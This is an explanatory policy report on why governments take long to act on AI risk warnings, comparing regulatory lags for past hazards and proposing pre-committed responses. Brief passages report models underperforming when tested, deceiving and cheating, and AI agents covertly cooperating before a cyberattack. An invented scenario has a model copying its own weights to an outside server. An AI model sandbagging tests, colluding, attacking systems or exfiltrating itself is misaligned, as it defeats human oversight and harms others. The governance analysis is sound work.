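# Government responses prepared in advance for AI risk warnings, and the delay before governments act

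## What happens between a warning about AI and a government's response?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, agency rules, executive orders and international agreements, most of which take a long time to produce. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, worked on the report, which is the second in a series that governments started at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

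The mismatch matters most when something goes wrong or looks as if it might. Someone has to notice a warning sign, others have to believe it, a body with legal authority has to choose a measure, and officials and companies have to carry it out. These steps can happen quickly, as when the US government forced a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) offline within hours in June 2026, but a new law usually takes far longer. One proposed remedy is to do part of the work before any warning sign appears.

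### Warnings, indicators and triggers

A warning is an observation that raises the estimated risk from AI. It can fall well short of proof.

Many warnings come from capability tests, in which evaluators give a model tasks that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as finding flaws in software or advising on laboratory work with pathogens. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that further testing might show a model to be past a danger threshold. The developers added safeguards as a precaution. Test scores often overstate what a model can do in practice. Tests could also miss a dangerous ability, because models have become better at telling a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse when tested than elsewhere.

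Incidents are harder to dismiss because the damage is real. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and members of Congress demanded urgent action (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*).

Some warnings reach a government only if an insider speaks up. Developers know which safety problems arose during training and how a model did on internal tests, but they publish only some of this information. They also have in-house systems more capable than any the public can use. Some governance frameworks therefore protect whistleblowers who disclose a risk to the authorities.

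A forecast can also become a warning when part of it comes true. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview in the AI policy publication Transformer, the computer scientist who chairs the international report pointed to early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness in frontier models. These were among several concerns that Bengio said "were only theoretical until this year". Such signs may do no damage themselves, but they make the rest of the forecast more credible.

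Forecasts are easier to use if someone has written down beforehand what would count. An indicator is a measurable sign, chosen in advance, of whether a risk is growing, and it resolves when the answer is known. Suppose a government institute adopts the indicator that, before 1 January 2028, a model will break into a simulated company network, unaided, in at least five of ten attempts at the institute's own laboratory. The indicator resolves as "yes" on the day a model succeeds for the fifth time, and as "no" if no model has done so before that date. The precise wording leaves little to argue about afterwards. One flaw is that the indicator will also resolve as "no" if the institute never gets access to the strongest model.

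Nobody has to act on an indicator until someone specifies what action must follow and under what condition. The indicator then becomes a trigger. For example, a developer might have to restrict access to a model within a week if the answer is "yes".

### The evidence dilemma

A government that has been warned may still have good reason to hesitate. AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so policymakers must choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for stronger evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They write that acting too early "can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", or even harmful ones, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations.

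Rules written early can become outdated, as thresholds on computing power show. Several governance schemes apply stricter requirements to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by using more computation when the model answers a question, and a training threshold may miss ability gained that way.

Another flaw in waiting is that solid evidence about a risk might not be available until models that clearly pose it already exist, as Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. The paper's example is chemical and biological weapons. A regulator would like to know which steps of weapons production a model can make easier, for what kind of person, and by how much, but in 2024 there were no cases to study because the worry concerned future models. (Karnofsky is married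 to the president of the AI developer Anthropic and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) Events since then fit the argument fairly well. In 2025 several developers still lacked conclusive evidence about their own models, and released them with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. As a compromise, it proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until more is known about the relevant capabilities. It assumes that safety research will speed up along with AI, so that developers foresee a deferred risk in time to build a defence. That may be enough time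 for developers, but a legislature that starts work only when the risk becomes apparent will probably need longer.

The evidence dilemma has an older and more general form, the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, and that the technology is hard to change later because people have built their lives and businesses around it. The evidence dilemma, however, would exist even if an AI model were easy to withdraw.

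### Three lags

The delay between a warning and a working response has three parts. The recognition lag lasts from the first sign of a hazard until officials accept that it is real. The decision lag lasts from then until the government makes a binding decision, and the implementation lag lasts from that decision until it takes effect.

The idea of dividing this delay into stages comes from economics. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Friedman (1948) asked whether governments could steady an economy by reacting to each downturn. He divided the delay into the time before the authorities recognise the need for action, the time from then until they act, and the time before the action has effects. Bordo and Schwartz (1983), in *The Importance of Stable Money*, restate the argument with two terms that economists still use. The inside lag is the time a monetary authority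 takes to respond to a disturbance, and the outside lag is the time the response takes to affect economic activity.

The inside lag includes the recognition and decision lags. It also includes most of the implementation lag, because Friedman counted administrative work, such as informing taxpayers of a change and circulating new forms, as part of the time before action. For AI, the outside lag would run from when a rule takes effect until the risk falls, which may take a while or never happen. For example, a rule on new models doesn't reduce the risk from a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) a developer has already published, because nobody can recall them.

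Recognizing a problem takes time even where the data are good. Economic statistics often take some months to show that a downturn has started and a few more to confirm a recession, according to Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, a textbook chapter. Governments have far less regular data on AI. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that a single annual edition of their international report could not keep pace with the field, and announced the first of a series of interim updates. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026, so it was already at least two months behind when it appeared.

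Friedman also saw that a late response can be worse than none. Stimulus meant for a recession can disrupt the economy further if it takes effect after recovery has begun. An AI rule could similarly go wrong by regulating a technique that developers have dropped. The comparison is limited, though, because economists can study many recessions, and economies usually recover eventually with or without help. A serious AI hazard might occur only once, and society might not recover from it.

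### An invented warning, with dates

On 1 March 2027 a developer's test team finds that a new model copied its own weights to an unauthorized outside server in six of fifty trials. The engineers suspect a fault in the test and run it again. On 20 April the developer informs a government AI institute. Lawyers for the two sides spend most of May and June negotiating access. The institute's own trials in July give much the same result, and outside experts review the work in August. On 9 September the responsible minister tells parliament that the risk is real. The recognition lag is a little over six months, even though no one involved has been especially slow.

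The government introduces a bill in November that would forbid developers from running any such model, even internally, without certified containment. Companies dispute the definition of self-copying, an election interrupts the session, and the second chamber sends the bill back with amendments. It becomes law on 20 March 2029, after a decision lag of just over eighteen months. That lag is a reasonable guess. During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, Transformer raised the concern that legislation begun only after a dangerous capability had appeared could take another 24 months.

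Nobody can certify containment yet. An agency still has to hire specialists, draft a technical standard and consult on it. The duty applies from 1 January 2030, more than nine months after the vote and thirty-four months after the first trials. The developer has been free to use the model the whole time, and competitors have very likely trained others that can do the same thing.

### Deciding before the warning comes

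A pre-committed response is an action a government has decided on, authorised and resourced before the warning that calls for it. Suppose the same government had prepared one in 2026. Its trigger is self-copying in at least three of fifty trials, confirmed by one rerun at the institute. Developers must grant access for the rerun within a week. The minister already has the power to order containment, the order has been drafted, and a laboratory is under contract to inspect the result.

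| Stage of the invented case | Without preparation | With a pre-committed response |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Official acceptance | 9 September 2027 | 12 April 2027 |
| Binding decision | 20 March 2029 | 13 April 2027 |
| Measure in force | 1 January 2030 | 20 April 2027 |

Recognition lag accounts for most of the remaining seven weeks. Deciding in advance what evidence will suffice shortens this lag, but someone still has to check that the test was sound.

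The contract with the laboratory matters as much as the minister's power. In Friedman's analysis, prescribing tax changes in advance removes the delay in deciding what to change, but not the administrative delay. Friedman preferred arrangements that need no new decision, such as unemployment insurance. The payment terms are already law and the offices that pay already exist, so spending rises with unemployment before anyone has declared a recession.

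The economists' evidence is mixed on whether such automatic arrangements give better results than case-by-case judgement. Friedman later proposed a fixed yearly growth rate for the money supply. Although Bordo and Schwartz favoured a rule of this kind, they report that officials using their discretion outperformed a rule of 3 or 4 percent in most simulations of the American economy from the Second World War to the mid-1960s. The rule did better in a later study of nine industrial countries, covering the late 1960s to the late 1970s. A trigger for AI could also turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a government would find the mistake harder to correct than a company would. A company can publish a revised policy whenever it likes, as Karnofsky points out, while each change to legislation means another political fight.

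Two of the four main ways governments can prepare are contingency plans and conditional laws. A contingency plan sets out who will do what in the first hours and days. It mainly saves time in implementation and usually creates no new legal powers. A legislature passes a conditional law in advance, but the law's duties or powers begin only when someone finds that a stated condition has been met. This allows the long debate to take place before the warning. AI companies' if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if X is observed, we will do Y", follow the same logic.

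Emergency powers give officials legal authority to act at once, outside ordinary procedure, for a limited purpose or time. They only partly fit the definition of a pre-committed response, because officials have the authority beforehand but often still have to choose a measure. Without a plan, that choice can take days, even when their powers are broad.

The fourth kind is an agreement made in advance, usually between governments, on what each will do if a given warning appears. Developers often serve users in many countries, so if a measure binds only one country's companies, the same capability may still be available from abroad.

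## How long did it take to regulate earlier technological hazards?

In the hypothetical case of the self-copying AI model, a government with no prepared response took thirty-four months to go from the first test results to a rule in force. Real governments have been much faster and much slower. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, states adopted two treaties within five months. Britain completed its ban on asbestos 101 years after one of its factory inspectors reported that the dust was harming workers.

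The table gives four dates for each of nine rules covering seven hazards. The first warning is an early recorded warning from someone with relevant expertise or direct evidence. Official acceptance is harder to date, and several entries in that column are judgement calls.

| Hazard and rule | First credible warning | Official acceptance | Rule adopted | In force | Warning to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
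| Nuclear accidents: notification treaty | 26 April 1986 | 28 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | 5 months |
| Nuclear accidents: assistance treaty | 26 April 1986 | 28 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 26 February 1987 | 5 months |
| Thalidomide: US drug law | November 1961 | November 1961 | 10 October 1962 | October 1962 (parts later) | 11 months |
| Recombinant DNA: US research guidelines | July 1974 | October 1974 | June 1976 | June 1976 | 23 months |
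| Ozone-depleting chemicals: Montreal Protocol | 1974 | 1977 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 13 years |
| Asbestos: British dust rules | 1898 | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 | 33 years |
| Leaded petrol: US limits | 1925 | 1973 | 1973 | 1975 (planned) | 48 years |
| Mercury: Minamata Convention | 1956 | 1968 | 10 October 2013 | 16 August 2017 | 57 years |
| Asbestos: completed British ban | 1898 | 1930 | 24 August 1999 | 24 November 1999 | 101 years |

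Some of these dates come from official texts, including the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and the British ban, *The Asbestos (Prohibitions) (Amendment) Regulations 1999*. The dates for thalidomide, recombinant DNA, the American lead limits and the mercury treaty are the commonly published ones.

The nine rules took between five months and 101 years to go from first warning to adoption, with a median of thirteen years. The median time from first warning to entry into force was about fourteen and a half years. Neither median describes a typical case, because four of the rules came within two years and the other five took thirteen years or more. The thirteen-year median stays the same if the two nuclear treaties are counted as one case and the two asbestos rules as another. It rises to twenty-three years if recombinant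 DNA is excluded because its guidelines never bound industry. Because the nine rules were hand-picked, they show that both fast and slow regulation are possible, but not how common either is.

The median recognition lag, the time officials took to accept that a hazard was real, is three years. The median decision lag, the time they then took to regulate it, is one year. British officials took thirty-two years to accept that asbestos dust caused disease, then about a year to write rules on it. The US Environmental Protection Agency accepted the danger of lead in petrol and limited it within a single year.

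Some of the apparent delay in recognizing hazards is probably delay in deciding to act, because officials have reason to avoid admitting a hazard until they are ready to respond. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite Ozonoff and Boden's 1987 argument that once an agency acknowledges a harmful effect, the public expects it to do something and may ask why it did not do more before. Japan's government did not concede that methylmercury caused Minamata disease until 1968, the year the company responsible stopped using the process that produced the methylmercury.

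### The fast cases

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. That September, states adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One sets up a system for notifying other countries of accidents that could send significant amounts of radioactive material across borders. It came into force a month later and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The other commits states to cooperate with each other and with the IAEA so that help arrives promptly. It needed the consent of only three states and took effect thirty days after the third consented, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1987).

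The drafters had earlier work to draw on. The preamble to the assistance convention mentions the IAEA's work, before the accident, on guidelines for mutual help in an emergency. Neither convention requires anyone to make a reactor safer.

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe limb defects in babies whose mothers took it in early pregnancy. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned about the drug in November 1961, and the manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany that month. Congress passed a stricter drug law less than a year later, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never approved thalidomide for sale. The law is best known for requiring manufacturers to prove that a new drug works, which had little to do with birth defects. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced the bill before the scandal, after long hearings on drug prices, so Congress already had a draft when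 the public began to demand a stricter law.

In July 1974, a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, which join DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the resulting microbes would be dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, set up an advisory committee that October and issued guidelines in June 1976. Institutions that broke them risked losing their grants. Companies that took no NIH money faced no such penalty, and Congress passed none of the bills that would have extended the rules to them. Recombinant DNA is the only one of the seven hazards on which a government acted quickly before anyone had been harmed.

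### The slow cases

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs. Officials ignored her report, though nobody refuted it, according to Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw an asbestos worker who said that the nine people he had worked with in one room had all died at about thirty. Murray told a government inquiry about the case in 1906, but added that the industry was said to be doing more to control dust, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. The Factory Department investigated twice more in the following decade and found too little evidence to act. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada considered the evidence strong enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

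A study published in 1930 by a medical inspector and a factory inspector changed officials' minds. The inspectors examined 363 asbestos workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them and in 66 percent of those with at least twenty years in the job. Dust rules followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. Counting the delay only until a rule takes effect can therefore make a government's response look much faster than it was.

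Asbestos diseases usually appear ten to forty years after exposure. Factories were getting cleaner, so manufacturers could argue that evidence of harm concerned conditions that no longer existed, and nobody could show for another few decades whether the new conditions were safe. AI developers could make a similar argument, since they have often replaced a model by the time anyone publishes a thorough study of it.

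Regulation of leaded petrol was also slow. Many experts warned of its health effects at an American hearing in 1925, and an equally effective alcohol additive was available, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Oil companies sold the leaded fuel anyway. For several decades, nearly all the research on it came from industry or scientists it paid. Independent scientists showed only in the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than before the industrial revolution. The United States set limits on lead in petrol in 1973, but manufacturers delayed them in court until 1976.

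In 1956, doctors identified a severe disease of the nervous system in Minamata, a town in southern Japan. Investigators attributed it to waste from a factory owned by Chisso, Japan's largest chemical manufacturer. The government did not stop the discharge or ban people from eating the contaminated fish. According to the European Environment Agency, this was because the government put industrial growth first. By September 2011, Japan had officially recognised 2,273 patients.

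The delay in the ozone case was in the middle of the range. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Ozone Timeline* starts with a 1974 paper in which the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were harming the ozone layer. Governments responded in 1977 with a plan for research and monitoring, so 1977 is a generous date for official acceptance. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and states adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

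### When the clock starts and stops

These figures depend most on which warning is treated as the first credible one. Most hazards produced a series of warnings of increasing strength, and a reasonable person could measure from a later one. The end date is just as open to dispute, because several rules may address the same hazard.

| Rule | Lag in the first table | Alternative count | New lag |
|---|---|---|---|
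| Montreal Protocol | 13 years | From the 1985 report of the ozone hole | 2 years |
| British asbestos dust rules | 33 years | From the 1928 medical reports that helped prompt the official study | 3 years |
| US lead limits | 48 years | From the geochemist Clair Patterson's 1965 paper on lead pollution | 8 years |
| Minamata Convention | 57 years | To Japan's own 1970 law on water pollution | 14 years |
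| Completed British asbestos ban | 101 years | From the 1960 paper linking asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer | 39 years |

With these substitutions, and the four fast rules left as they were, the median falls from thirteen years to about two.

The lags in the fast cases also grow if they are measured between different dates. Measured from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the two nuclear conventions took seven and a half years. A treaty on the safety of reactors themselves came only in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Doctors had reported nerve damage from thalidomide by the end of 1960, and counting from then doubles the lag for the drug law. For companies that took no NIH money, the lag in regulating recombinant DNA never ended.

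The time it took to regulate a hazard can depend heavily on which event counts as the end, as it does for asbestos. Britain banned the blue and brown types in 1985 and the white type, the last legal one, in 1999, as Kazan-Allen explains in *Asbestos Finally Banned in the United Kingdom*. Even then, white asbestos already in buildings could stay until the end of its service life, so exposure continued after the ban.

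Where to start measuring the lag depends on what the measurement is for. Someone assessing whether a prepared response would have helped needs to start from the earliest warning on which officials could sensibly have agreed to act. Deane's report could have justified a survey of workers' health, though hardly a ban, and Gee and Greenberg point out that long-term surveys were possible at the time. If the government had already committed to investigating any such report, the findings of 1930 might have come many years earlier.

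Officials can wait a long time for evidence that nobody is collecting. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* gives the example of BSE, or mad cow disease, which British vets first identified in 1986. Research into whether cows pass it to their calves began in 1989. Experiments on whether cattle could catch the related sheep disease, a favoured explanation of BSE's origin, began in 1996. Meanwhile, the government cited the absence of evidence to reassure the public.

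### How famous failures distort the picture

Several of the slow cases above come from *Late lessons from early warnings*, the best-known attempt to study such delays together, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume has fourteen case studies. In many of them, years or decades passed between a specific warning and effective action, and in some the delay exceeded a century. The volume's *Conclusions* add that regulators sometimes could not have foreseen the consequences of inaction. Before 1974, for example, nobody had reason to suspect that CFCs harmed the ozone layer.

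These histories are useful, but they are a poor basis for estimating the average delay before regulation. The second volume's editors chose topics on advice from an advisory board and other experts, and asked for chapters from people who had already studied the hazard extensively. These people know the case best, but are perhaps less likely than others to conclude that the alarm was overdone. Warnings that regulators deal with within six months also seldom become famous cases, so the average delay in such a collection will tend to be longer than the average across all warnings.

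A second, opposite bias makes delays look shorter. The first table includes only hazards that governments eventually regulated, because a lag can't be computed without a rule. It omits hazards that are still unregulated, whose lags grow every year. The sample therefore leaves out some of the shortest delays and some of the longest, and nobody knows which omission matters more.

Hindsight affects the starting dates too. Deane's report stands out today because asbestos turned out to be so deadly, but it described asbestos as one of four dusty trades that came under observation that year. The agency tried to limit this problem by asking its authors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", as the trade publication edie reported in *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. This may make the judgements fairer, but it does not make the cases more representative.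 A better estimate would require a list of all the warnings one regulator received in a given year and what happened after each.

### False alarms

A government that acts quickly on warnings will sometimes act on wrong ones. The agency's first volume has no such cases. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume was meant to fill that gap. It builds on a 2007 paper by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

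Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and checked each against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose it. Four cases qualified. They listed 28 of the others as real risks, including damage to the ozone layer, 32 as scientifically unresolved, and 11 as cases on which regulators had never acted. Another seven looked harmless only if one ignored part of the risk, and in the remaining six, reducing one risk might increase another.

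The four genuine false alarms all happened in the United States: a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and extra planting of maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings and that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Four out of 88 doesn't measure how often precautionary rules turn out to be unnecessary, because the 88 cases are complaints that critics chose to publish, and a few publications supplied most of them. Among the 45 cases that regulators had acted on and science had largely settled, four is about 9 percent, and some of the open cases may yet be added to the four. The definition also excludes costly rules against real but small risks, which is what many critics mean by overregulation. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge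 that other researchers might classify the cases differently. Even so, so few examples from critics' own lists count against the belief that regulators constantly act on imaginary dangers.

In 1976 the US government acted quickly on a mistaken warning of a swine flu pandemic. In late January twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, a decision he later defended by saying "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it". Congress approved the money with little debate, and the final bill reached Ford about four months after the outbreak. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease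 that seemed more common among vaccinated people, and six of the patients had died. The government suspended the programme.

One member of the government's vaccine committee had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The stockpile would have been a pre-committed response, triggered by that sign. By some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected the idea during a break in the meeting because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. Their reasoning was sound as far as it went, since a government has to start a slow measure earlier, when the evidence is weaker. Faster distribution would have let officials wait for better evidence.

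Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms do less lasting damage because governments can quickly discover them. This was true of the swine flu false alarm, which cost federal, state and local governments more than $200 million, including lawsuits. A Dutch study that Gee and Greenberg cite estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims. Food irradiation fits Hansen and Tickner's suggestion less well, because the FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and did not allow the irradiation of spices until 1983.

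### What the fast cases share

The seven hazards only partly support the idea that governments move quickly when a hazard has visible victims, few producers and good substitutes, and when an agency already exists to deal with it.

Visible victims helped speed up regulation after thalidomide and Chernobyl, both of which were focusing events, meaning sudden harms that draw political attention. But the recombinant DNA guidelines were adopted without any victims, while the government took twelve years to admit the cause of the disease in Minamata, where victims were visible. Having few producers does not distinguish the fast cases from the slow ones either. A single company was polluting Minamata Bay, and its economic importance seems to have protected it. Having few producers probably makes a rule easier to write and enforce, but it also makes opposition easier to organise.

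Substitutes make a rule easier to adopt, but they don't give anyone a reason to adopt it. Leaded petrol had substitutes from the beginning. Mineral wool, a substitute for asbestos, insulated many American oil refineries by the 1940s and 1950s, but asbestos cartels worked to suppress substitutes, and asbestos stayed cheap because its price didn't include the cost of the disease it caused.

Having an agency already in place looks more important. The FDA, the NIH and the IAEA all existed when the warnings came, and the Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, limited lead within three years. But an existing agency did not ensure fast regulation in Britain, where the factory inspectorate itself reported the danger of asbestos in 1898. In the three fast cases, officials also had something they could use at once: a bill already before Congress, grants to which the NIH could attach conditions,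 and the IAEA's earlier guidelines.

That is encouraging for preparing responses in advance, but rules may be adopted quickly simply because they require little of powerful industries. The nuclear treaties require information and cooperation, and the NIH guidelines applied to scientists who had asked for restraint themselves. The 1962 drug law fits this explanation badly, because it placed a heavy burden on drug companies. It also had the most complete text of the three already written when the scandal broke.

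## Which steps of lawmaking and diplomacy take the most time?

Congress could pass its 1962 drug law within a year of the thalidomide warning because Senator Kefauver's bill already existed. A government without a draft has to write one, win votes for it, and then set up whatever the law needs before anyone has to comply. The votes take days. In cases with reliable dates, governments spend most of the time reaching agreement before the final vote or preparing to apply the law after it.

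### Bills and agency rules in the United States

A bill in Congress needs a majority in the House of Representatives, usually sixty of the hundred votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. This can happen quickly in an emergency. Senators introduced the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law worth about $2 trillion, on 19 March 2020, and the president signed it eight days later. A less urgent bill usually sits in committee until it lapses at the end of the two-year Congress. Members introduced about 16,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, and fewer than 300 became law. An average time from introduction to signature therefore covers only the few bills that passed, and it leaves out earlier attempts to pass the same law. For example, the White House proposed a law on toxic chemicals in 1971, and it passed in 1976, in the third Congress to consider it.

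Many American laws leave the details to an agency, which starts a second process. The agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers them and issues a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. From 1981 to 2010, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, took between 15 months and 19 years to issue a standard, and more than seven years on average. These figures come from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials and outside experts blamed growing procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the strict test that courts apply when they review OSHA's work. A GAO director told a Senate committee that a quarter of the standards took ten years or more, and that in some cases GAO could not tell why, according to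 *GAO Chief* in the trade publication EHS Today.

OSHA is unusually slow. An earlier GAO review of sixteen rules found that they took an average of about four years, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, analyzed more than twenty years of federal data and found that rules with large economic effects took an average of 2.4 years, rising to 3.4 years for those finished in 2015. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of only 13 months and argues that long delays are a problem at particular agencies.

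These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Public Citizen counts from a rule's first listing on the government's regulatory agenda, as Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) explains, and covers only the most expensive rules. A few very slow rules also raise an average much more than a median. An AI safety rule would probably be slow. According to the Cato Institute, the median rule from the agency that runs Medicare takes just over a year, while OSHA, which expects industry to fight nearly everything it proposes, averaged a decade on the four rules it issued in the period studied.

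### The European Union and its AI Act

The European Union makes most of its laws through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission proposes a text, and both the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers must approve it. Their negotiators usually settle differences in closed meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. The 415 laws completed in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term took an average of 20 months from proposal to signature, or 24 months excluding urgent laws, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. Laws that needed a second reading took an average of 39 months, compared with 17 months for those passed at first reading, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024).

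The averages leave out proposals that are stuck. For example, member states twice rejected provisional deals on a 2016 social security proposal, and it was still unfinished in 2024.

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to how much harm they could do, took longer than most laws. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, except those of Parliament's two votes, which come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024).

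| Step | Date | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | |
| Council agrees its position | 6 December 2022 | 19.5 |
| Parliament agrees its position | 14 June 2023 | 6 |
| Negotiators reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 6 |
| Parliament approves the deal | 13 March 2024 | 3 |
| Council approves the deal | 21 May 2024 | 2 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 2.5 |

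The EU AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and the Council spent half of that time settling its own position. Parliament worked on the proposal at the same time and finished six months later. Little was left to negotiate after the deal of December 2023, but almost eight more months passed while lawyers and translators checked the text and both institutions voted.

Most of the Act did not apply when it entered into force. Its duties start in stages, and the implementation lag differs greatly between them. The recognition lag cannot be measured because the Act responded to many separate concerns about AI. But in October 2020, EU leaders asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI. The next table treats that request as official acceptance and the Council's vote in May 2024 as the binding decision.

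| Duty | Decision lag | Implementation lag | Applies from | Implementation as share of the two lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 44 months | 8 months | 2 February 2025 | 16% |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 44 months | 14 months | 2 August 2025 | 25% |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 44 months | 42 months | 2 December 2027 | 49% |
| High-risk systems inside products | 44 months | 50 months | 2 August 2028 | 54% |

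Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The second high-risk group covers AI built into products such as medical devices. The row for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, needs a caveat because the 2021 proposal had no specific duties for them. Legislators added these duties while the bill was under way, which probably saved years compared with starting a new law. However, the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026.

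The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for products. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the first deadline by sixteen months and the second by twelve. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons: the technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. According to a timetable from FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, some high-risk systems that public authorities use have until August 2030, more than nine years after the original law was proposed.

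The postponement was fast. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The Council said legislators had given the new dates "utmost priority" because of the August deadline, in a statement reproduced in the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The original Act had no comparable deadline for a deal, though it was also much longer and more contested.

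### Treaties

Negotiating a treaty is slow for similar reasons, and ratification then adds a wait that no single government controls. A state that signs a treaty usually signals only that it intends to join. It becomes bound when it ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament, and the treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it.

The Minamata Convention on mercury took almost four years to negotiate and nearly as long to ratify. Governments agreed in February 2009 to negotiate it, settled the text in January 2013, and adopted and signed it that October. The convention required fifty ratifications and reached that number in May 2017. It took effect three months later.

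Negotiators can shorten the last stage by requiring fewer ratifications before a treaty takes effect, though the treaty then binds fewer countries at first. Requiring particular countries to ratify can delay it indefinitely. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999. The Paris climate agreement required 55 parties responsible for at least 55 percent of global emissions to join, but no particular country, and took effect within eleven months of its adoption in December 2015.

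States can also apply a treaty provisionally before they ratify it. The European Parliament complains that over a quarter of the international agreements in its 2019–2024 term took effect provisionally before it could vote on consent. By then, a refusal would have meant undoing arrangements already in operation.

### What the fast routes give up

The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. The House of Commons dealt with every stage in one day, without the usual committee hearings of outside witnesses. Officials started from a draft they had prepared for an influenza pandemic, so a bill of more than 300 pages was ready almost at once. To make up for the lack of scrutiny, most of the powers expired after two years, and the Commons could vote every six months on whether to keep them. Prosecutors later reviewed the first 44 charges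 under the Act and found all of them wrong, though hurried police training may have contributed more to this than hurried drafting.

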